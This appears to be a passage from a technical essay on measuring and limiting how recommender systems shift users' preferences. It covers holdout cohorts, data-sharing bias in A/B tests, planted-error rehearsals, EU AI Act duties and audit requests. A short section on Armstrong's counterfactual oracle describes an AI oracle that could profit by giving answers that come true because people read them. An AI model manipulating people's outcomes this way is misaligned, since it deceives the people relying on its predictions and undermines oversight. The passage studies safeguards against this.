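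Suppose sensational clips raise a viewer's taste for them by 0.01 a week on a near-random feed and by 0.04 on a feed full of them. If the model fits a single number for this effect and weights every row equally, its estimate is 0.025 after the first round and 0.0385 after ten. By then, the model overstates the clips' contribution to the natural preference shift almost fourfold, which makes the penalty too lenient. Engineers can give the old rows more weight or have the model fit a separate number for each kind of feed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, the reference data kept the loop stable by making up a fixed share of every round, but a frozen log's share shrinks as new data is added.

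Neither remedy makes the old data current. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It warns that lessons from a platform's older experiments can become outdated, and that new users can make an experiment's sample unlike the later population. An earlier recommender may also have shaped the people recorded in a frozen log.

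A frozen log is still useful as a fixed check. If the refitted model predicts the behavior recorded in the log less accurately than the old model did, either people have changed since then or the refit has introduced an error. The team can't tell which from the log alone, but they will know to investigate.

### A standing cohort

A company can assign a random share of arriving users to a reference policy and keep them on it. Suppose the average taste for sensational clips starts at 0.30 in both groups and after a year is 0.36 among users on the reference policy and 0.48 among everyone else. The natural preference shift is then 0.06, and the deployed policy's influence is the remaining 0.12. The company can check the human-dynamics model against both numbers.

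The company should assign people to a policy when they join, because moving existing users to the reference policy would measure how they recover from the old one. It also has to measure taste the same way in both groups, since people who receive different clips will click differently even if they want the same things. To do this, it could occasionally show everyone the same test slate or ask everyone the same questions.

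Twitter kept a cohort of this kind for years. When it introduced machine-learned ranking of the home timeline in 2016, it excluded a random 1% of its users, who continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline. In mid-2020, ranking increased the reach of tweets by Canada's Liberal legislators by 43% and by its Conservative legislators by 167%. The study measured what people saw, but not whether the two groups' political preferences had diverged after four years, which a human-dynamics model would have to predict.

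Other holdouts show why duration can matter. Sigerson and colleagues describe one at Facebook, where the ranking for a random group of users included fewer terms for content quality. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. At Pandora, the music service, some effects of changing the number of ads more than doubled between two months and a year.

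Most workshop participants nevertheless considered such reversals rare. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests analyzed, the launch decision would have been the same at two weeks as at two months. That is good evidence for short tests of engagement, but it doesn't show whether preferences settle as quickly. Long holdouts also take engineering work and deprive some people of a better product, so platforms tend to reserve them for their most important changes.

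### What spoils the comparison

The policy can still influence people in the cohort indirectly, because they talk to people outside it. Twitter's control group saw posts that users with ranked timelines had shared. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. In the example above, if a quarter of the policy's influence reaches the cohort through friends, the cohort ends the year at 0.39. The natural preference shift then appears to be 0.09 instead of 0.06, and the policy's influence appears to be 0.09 instead of 0.12.

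Assigning whole countries or groups of friends to one policy reduces contact between people under different policies, but makes the estimate less precise. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) expect the error to grow roughly with the square root of the group size, so groups of 100 people would make it about ten times as large as assigning people individually.

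Brennan and colleagues mainly study a less visible kind of contact, through training data. In an ordinary A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a system, both versions often learn from everyone's data. They call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. They simulated 100 users, 1,000 items and four recommenders, and compared each recommender's results in tests with shared data to its results when it served everyone. In the worst cases, the tests with shared data overstated how often users took up an item by nearly a factor of ten.

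Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the bias in a real test, in which a large platform promoted recently published content in countries that made up a quarter of its market. Viewing of recent content also rose in the control countries, and it rose most in those whose viewing overlapped with the treated countries'. They caution that this before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous proof.

Sharing data between two algorithms in a test can make the worse one look better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, analyse a greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the best average so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a poor option, and its expected losses grow in proportion to time. If it shares data with an algorithm that explores, its expected losses stop growing, because the other algorithm does the exploring. The exploring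 algorithm's expected losses still grow with the logarithm of time, so it looks worse in the test, even though it would do far better than the greedy algorithm if each ran alone.

How much this affects a cohort depends on the reference policy. Random selection doesn't learn, so the data can influence only the deployed policy, which gains extra exploration data from the cohort. That does no harm if the company intends to keep the cohort, but the results may not hold if it later closes the cohort down. A reference policy that does learn, such as an older recommender that still retrains on everyone's data, will gradually become more like the deployed one. Something similar may have happened in the experiment with celebrity sleep reminders. Luo and colleagues note that the platform's recommender trained on pooled data, so the change probably affected the control group in part, and they treat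 their estimates as lower bounds.

One remedy is to train each system only on its own group's data, but a recommender that serves 1% of users would then have 1% of the data and would perform worse for that reason alone. Brennan and colleagues mention a fairer design that compares two small groups of equal size and leaves everyone else out of the analysis. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the data together and weighting each training example according to how likely each system was to produce it. Brennan and colleagues say this likelihood may be hard to estimate in practice.

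Li and colleagues offer a warning sign that is easier to check. If the company moves more users to the system that looks better in the test and overall results get worse, the test has probably ranked the two systems wrongly. This works for engagement, which the company can observe for every user, but for preference change the company would first need a trustworthy measure.

Simulation makes it easier to see how much distortion a remedy leaves, because it can produce interference-free data that a live platform doesn't have. *BAFF* (2026), which filters shared logs in advertising tests, compares each resulting model with one trained on such simulated data.

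People also leave, and those most affected by the reference policy may be the first to go, as on Kalra's random feed. People who have turned personalization off themselves may be a poor substitute for the cohort, though using them would avoid imposing an experiment on anyone. In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) compared users who had opted out of a Twitter feature with users who hadn't, for four features including the ranked timeline. They used a simple difference in averages and three standard statistical adjustments, and checked the estimates against a randomized experiment. Every method did poorly on every feature, and for three of the four features the estimates had the wrong sign.

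People who opt out of the deployed policy have usually already had some exposure to it. Milli and colleagues give the example of someone who turns off friend suggestions but keeps the friends the feature found. For a human-dynamics model, that person's data belongs with data from the deployed policy's users.

Even a perfectly isolated cohort would watch content made for the deployed policy. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes a platform that redesigned its thumbnails (the small preview images in a feed) and launched the change in two phases. Tests before each launch found no significant effect, but analyses afterwards found an improvement. One plausible explanation is that creators had updated their images to suit the new format, which they had little reason to do while only a few users saw it.

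Suppose sensational clips made up 5% of a platform's library before the new policy, and creators respond to the policy's rewards until such clips make up 20%. A feed that picks clips at random will then show four times as many sensational clips as before. The preferences of the cohort that sees this feed will shift partly because of the policy's effect on creators, and the company will count that part of the shift as natural. Assigning viewers to feeds at random can't remove this effect, because both the random feed and the policy's feed draw on the same library. The company could keep the random feed at the library's original mix of categories, but the clips within each category will still have changed.

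### Newcomers before their first exposure

New users can provide the other quantity the penalty needs, their initial preferences. Before the policy chooses anything for a new user, the company shows an evenly mixed slate or asks a few questions, and stores the answers. It can then check the network that Carroll and colleagues use to infer initial preferences by comparing these answers with the network's estimates from a year of later behaviour. Using the stored answers as the baseline also keeps the baseline from rising with each refit.

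A new user's first few choices reveal little about that person, though the average over thousands of new users can be precise. The larger problem is that the platform has already influenced new users before they join. Someone who joins a five-year-old video platform has probably seen its clips elsewhere, and may have joined because of what the feed is known for. This year's newcomers may therefore be a poor guide to what earlier users wanted when they joined.

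Newcomer records are much more useful when combined with a cohort. If the company records people's preferences on arrival, randomly assigns them to the reference or the deployed policy, and measures their preferences again later, it can compare how preferences change under each policy in comparable groups.

### Training on held-out data, or only testing

The cohort may be the only current source of evidence about the natural preference shift. If a company uses it only for testing, it may keep finding the same error without giving the model any data to correct it. If the company trains on all the cohort's data, it loses its independent test. It can instead divide the cohort by person, using some people's data for training and other people's for testing. Dividing by week would put the same people in both sets, so a model could score well on the test by fitting those people's habits.

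Repeated testing on the same group also makes its results less reliable. Suppose ten candidate models are equally good, and chance shifts each one's measured error independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the ten will on average look 0.015 better than it is, and the best of 100 will look 0.025 better. Chance errors are partly correlated when models are tested on the same people, so the gap is usually smaller, but it grows as a team keeps adjusting its model to the same test.

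Twitter's holdout had a related problem. Huszár and colleagues report that the company had used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so comparing the groups no longer gave an independent assessment of the ranked timeline. The group with the chronological feed still provided valid data on what happened without ranking.

New test groups solve this but start without a history. A company that refits its model every quarter and wants a year of evidence from each group could start a new group every quarter, so that four are always running. At each refit, one group completes its year, and the team uses that group's data for a single final test of the already chosen model. The data can then go into training.

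Some teams will prefer to predict the one-year result from the first few weeks. Sigerson and colleagues say that validating this shortcut requires at least some long experiments. They also warn that optimization can make the early measure stop predicting the later one. If past users who were active after seven days were usually still active after 60, a team might send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60. A policy optimized against an early sign of preference change could likewise make that sign stop predicting the later change.

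### The counterfactual oracle

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a stricter form of the same idea for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions can gain by giving answers that come true because people read them. In Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle*, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. The oracle is rewarded for accuracy only when its answer is hidden, and its reward is fixed otherwise, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

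With one question a day and a 1% chance of hiding the answer, the oracle would have about four scored answers a year. Each resembles a member of the cohort, because the prediction couldn't have affected the outcome. If a company chose its human-dynamics model only by accuracy on the cohort, it would no longer favour models whose policies make people predictable. But the company would learn nothing about the model's errors in predicting the deployed policy's own effects, so it would still need the ordinary log to find them.

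The oracle's earlier answers can still affect its hidden ones, because people have read the earlier answers and may have acted on them. Similarly, the cohort lives among people whom the deployed policy has influenced.

### Whether any reference policy is neutral

One objection is that every way of choosing content favours something. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), news outlets are much more dominant in Twitter's chronological timeline than in the ranked one. The chronological timeline is also vulnerable to a kind of spam that the ranked one isn't. Kalra's random feed leaned towards the average user's tastes, and Carroll and colleagues offer random slates only as an approximation to their ideal.

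The objection is correct, and it can change whether a policy passes. In the earlier example, the deployed policy raised taste for sensational clips by 0.18 in a year and random selection raised it by 0.06, so the policy's influence was 0.12. Suppose taste rises by 0.13 in a second cohort with a chronological feed. Relative to that cohort, the policy's influence is only 0.05. If the penalty allows an influence of 0.10, the policy passes when compared with the chronological feed but fails when compared with random selection. Running both cohorts at least shows whether the choice of reference matters. When the results differ, more data won't settle which reference is right, because that depends on which changes people ought to be protected from.

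The objection is weaker when the company uses a cohort to test the human-dynamics model. Even if a chronological feed favours news outlets, the company can still check whether the model correctly predicts what happens to the feed's users.

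## Running a refit and judging whether it was sound

A team with randomized data and a held-out log still has to decide whether to release the next policy. The order of the steps matters because a team that sees the results before choosing its limit, baseline and model can pick ones that let its policy pass.

### Before the new data arrive

The team first writes down what influence is permitted, the reference policy, where initial preferences come from, and the period over which it will measure change. It also records how much data it needs and which results will lead it to release, restrict or stop the policy.

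The limit can vary by content. Fybish and Susnjak propose rating a model by the strength of its influence and the severity of the consequences, and using both to decide how much intervention it needs. A company might accept an influence of 0.02 a week on a taste for cooking videos but much less on a taste for extreme dieting.

For every choice the policy makes, the log should record the policy version, the propensity, whether the choice came from a random draw, and what the person saw. The policy version is easy to overlook, but without it the team can't use differences between rounds to separate people's own drift from the policy's influence.

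Training on old logs costs money. The simulation in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* limits this cost after its first year by retraining on the latest twelve months plus a fixed set of initial data. A company that does the same should also keep all its older randomized data, which may contain the only examples of actions the current policy avoids.

Before fitting anything, the team checks the data's coverage. It counts how many people received the actions that the reference policy would produce, and how many received the full sequences of those actions.

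### Models that agree on the log

Many models may fit a log about equally well, and statisticians call such a collection a *Rashomon set*. For a penalty, the important question is how much these models disagree about the policy's influence. Since retrained copies of one model can share an error, the team can search for the disagreement directly:

find the largest and smallest I(M) among models M with loss(M) ≤ best loss + δ

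Here I(M) is the influence that model M predicts for the candidate policy, and δ is the margin within which the team counts models as equally good. One training run pushes the predicted influence as high as the log allows, and another pushes it as low. For neural networks, the search may miss the true extremes, so the real range can be wider than the one it finds.

The margin for treating two models as tied has to be very small. Suppose 8,000 viewers see 40% of the usual number of sensational clips for 13 weeks, and another 1,000, chosen at random, see none. Weekly changes in preference have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the true influence of the usual number of clips is 0.04 a week. A model in which this influence is 0.01, with its estimate of drift adjusted to compensate, has a squared error only about 0.04% above the best model's. Most engineers would call that a tie, but with 117,000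 viewer-weeks, sampling noise accounts for a difference of only about 0.003%. The data are therefore clearly enough to rule out the wrong model, but a margin of 0.1% would keep it.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because nearly all of the error comes from individual variation. The mistake is much easier to see when you compare the predicted and actual averages for each randomized group.

### A rule for release

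The team can base its decision on the range of influence that remains after this comparison, including sampling error:

- If the whole range is below the limit and the model also predicts the held-out log correctly, release the policy.
- If the whole range is above the limit, stop it.
- Otherwise, restrict the policy and collect the data that would narrow the range.

A policy whose model fails the held-out test also stays restricted, even if the range looks safe. Carroll and colleagues similarly say that policies with shifts far from the baseline should be flagged for investigation. The team should have a simple fallback ready to replace a stopped policy, because the previous policy is a doubtful choice if it was approved with the same faulty model.

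### Two refits for 10,000 viewers

In the running example, all 10,000 viewers see the clips every week. The clips add 0.04 to their preference, on top of a drift of 0.01. The limit is 0.02, and the company's model estimates the clips' influence at 0.01.

The company's first refit uses only the policy's log, so it estimates the influence as 0.01 or 0.025, depending on how training starts. A search for the extremes, assuming that neither drift nor influence is negative, gives a range of 0 to 0.05. The log can't narrow this range, so the company restricts the policy to 40% of the usual number of clips. If the influence is proportional to the number of clips, it is then at most 0.02, just within the limit.

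At the same time, the company withholds the clips from 2,000 randomly chosen viewers for 13 weeks. It uses half of these viewers to fit the next model and the other half to test it. The ranges for the second refit assume that the estimates equal the true values.

| Step | First refit, policy's log alone | Second refit, with randomized cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Limit and baseline | 0.02 a week above a feed without the clips | Unchanged |
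| Coverage | Nobody went without the clips | 2,000 viewers went without them for 13 weeks |
| Influence at the full amount | 0 to 0.05 | 0.031 to 0.049 |
| Influence at 40% of that amount | 0 to 0.02 | 0.0124 to 0.0196 |
| Held-out test | Not possible | New model predicts a rise of 0.01 without the clips, as observed; old model predicted 0.04 |
| Decision | Restrict to 40% | Keep the 40% policy and refuse the full amount |

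The estimate for the full amount still depends on the effect being proportional, because nobody in the second log saw that many clips. The estimate for the 40% policy is a direct measurement, but it is close to the limit, so the company should expect some later refits to give an unclear result.

### Rehearsing with a planted error

A team can test its refit procedure on simulated people before relying on it. The engineers simulate users whose preferences follow known rules, and someone else alters the starting model so that it gets one effect wrong. The team runs the whole loop without knowing what the error is, then counts how many refits led it to approve a policy it would have rejected with a correct model.

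The example with 10,000 viewers is simple enough to work out by hand. The planted error is that the model estimates an influence as 0.01 when it is actually 0.04. The table gives average results for four ways of refitting when the team approves any policy with an estimated influence below 0.02.

| Refit procedure | Estimated influence in rounds 1 to 4 | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's log alone, starting from the old model | 0.010, 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 | Every round |
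| Latest log alone, from scratch with a small penalty on large parameters | 0.025, 0, 0.025, 0 | Every second round |
| Clips withheld from a random 5%, 20 training steps from the old model | 0.013, 0.017, 0.019, 0.022 | First three rounds |
| Clips withheld from a random 5%, all logs kept, trained until the fit stops improving | 0.040, 0.040, 0.040, 0.040 | None |

The second procedure shows why a rehearsal should continue after the error first disappears. The third procedure has the randomized data it needs but corrects the model slowly. Only 5% of viewers provide a comparison between seeing the clips and not seeing them, so training corrects the total change nearly 80 times faster than the split of that change between drift and influence. In this example, each training step halves the error in the total, so a team watching the overall fit would see little reason to continue after 20 steps.

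The planted errors should vary. For example, a model might treat harmless content as harmful, miss an effect that takes months to appear, or miss one that occurs in only 2% of people. The team should also run the loop with no planted error to find out how often the procedure restricts a policy that is fine.

Several published simulators could supply parts of such a test. Carroll and colleagues' simulator fits best because its preference dynamics are known. On their measure, a policy trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse than one that pursued only immediate engagement, which scored 40% worse than the penalized policy. A rehearsal could check whether this ranking holds after repeated refits.

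*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate simulator, RecLoop, with public code. Each simulated user is a language model with a profile based on a real customer's Amazon history. In every round, each user picks one item from a list, and the recommender then retrains on everyone's choices. The simulator periodically updates the users' profiles to reflect their choices. The researchers ran 15 rounds with 5,000 users on office products and 20,000 on toys and games. They chose simulation partly because each algorithm keeps changing the environment that produces its data, which would make a study with real users over many rounds hard to control or repeat.

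Nobody set the strength of the recommender's influence in RecLoop, so a team would have to measure it by running a second copy of the same users under a reference policy. The users are also easier to work with than real people. They always choose something, and their original profile remains as an anchor when their preferences are updated, which may limit how far those preferences can move.

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, users who follow a recommendation pick from the list with probabilities proportional to the recommender's own scores. That is reasonable for studying what people buy, but not for a planted-error test, because the users' choices would confirm the recommender's mistakes. In a rehearsal, choices have to come from rules that the model under test doesn't determine. The team should also repeat each run with new random draws, as *The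 Diversity Paradox revisited* does five times for each configuration.

None of these studies plants an error in a human-dynamics model. Such a test would be most informative when the procedure fails, because a procedure that can't correct a known error in simple simulated people is unlikely to do better with real ones. Success is weaker evidence, because engineers can plant only errors they have thought of, and real people may change in ways that no version of the model can represent.

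### Signs of an entrenched error

One warning sign is that prediction error falls while the policy shows less varied content. Suppose a model's average error is 0.02 on common content and 0.10 on rare content. If rare content falls from 30% of the log to 5%, the overall error drops from 0.044 to 0.024 even though the model hasn't improved. Recalculating the error with the original mix would still give 0.044.

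The team should measure variety in more than one way. Yang and colleagues studied recommenders that represent each item as a short sequence of codes and generate recommendations one code at a time. These generally kept users' feeds more varied than traditional recommenders did, but the codes they generated could still become more concentrated over the rounds. A team that checked only the feeds could miss this narrowing.

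Another sign is an estimate of influence that depends on the starting model. The team can check for this by refitting from the old model and from a deliberately different one. If both refits fit the log but give different estimates of the clips' influence, the log doesn't determine the estimate.

The baseline, which is the company's estimate of normal preferences, may also move towards the preferences of people under the deployed policy. This can happen for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a change in public taste, but newcomers' recorded preferences should then move too. If they stay the same while the baseline moves, the baseline probably includes some of the policy's influence.

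If any of these signs appears, the team should restrict the policy until it can explain the sign using randomized data. Seeing none of them after one refit is only mildly reassuring. Fybish and Susnjak cite work showing that the effects of a feedback loop may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

### What EU law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers this kind of feedback loop in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

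These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties will apply from the new dates even if the standards are late again.

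Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, credit, education, insurance and law enforcement. It doesn't list ordinary video feeds or general chat assistants, though a similar system can be high-risk if it serves a listed purpose. The European Commission gives the example of a system that evaluates candidates and influences which vacancies jobseekers see. If such a system learned from jobseekers' clicks while changing what jobs they wanted, Article 15(4) could apply to the whole loop described here.

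It is less clear whether a refit every few months counts as continuing to learn. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the clause as aimed at online learning, in which a system updates itself during use. They say systems trained offline may still fall under Article 15(1), which requires consistent performance throughout a system's life. AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisor, says in a non-binding guide that the measures for continuous learning should also cover systems that developers retrain through an update process. AESIA's reading suits the clause's purpose better, because a quarterly refit on the policy's own logs creates the same feedback as a daily one.

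These duties may not apply to older systems. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could argue that a refit changes the model's parameters but not its design.

Feeds and chat assistants are still subject to the Act's ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques, which has applied since February 2025. The ban covers only techniques that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, so it would be hard to apply to a slow change in taste that nobody has measured.

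The EU's Digital Services Act provides another route for the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers vetted by a national regulator can obtain non-public data to study systemic risks and the measures platforms take against them. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create serious security problems. Researchers can only get data the platform holds, so they can't get results from an experiment that nobody ran. The Act also requires these platforms to undergo an independent audit every year.

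### What an auditor could ask for

An auditor who receives only the deployed policy's log can repeat the company's fit and confirm its accuracy, but will have the same blind spots. A useful request would include:

- the dated record of the limit, baseline and release rule, with any later changes;
- logs with propensities and policy versions, and counts of people who received the reference policy's actions and sequences;
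- the highest and lowest influence predicted by models that fit equally well, with the margin and training settings used;
- the cohort's random assignments and results, including who left;
- the results of planted-error rehearsals, including the errors that survived;
- every decision to release, restrict or stop a policy, and the evidence available at the time.

The regulator AESIA already recommends some of this for high-risk systems. It advises developers to track where their data came from, update the documentation after each retraining, and set minimum acceptable values for their measures of robustness. If developers can't guarantee those values, AESIA recommends a way to alert a human operator or shut the system down. A team could adapt this advice by making an uncertain estimate of influence one of the conditions for restricting a policy.

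The auditor should also be able to run new fits, because a company can make a range look narrow by choosing similar models. For a large platform, the auditor may have to do this on the company's computers, which would also avoid handing over people's viewing histories. If the company has never randomized what people see and has no other suitable held-out data, the auditor should report the policy's influence as unknown, even if the model predicts the log well.
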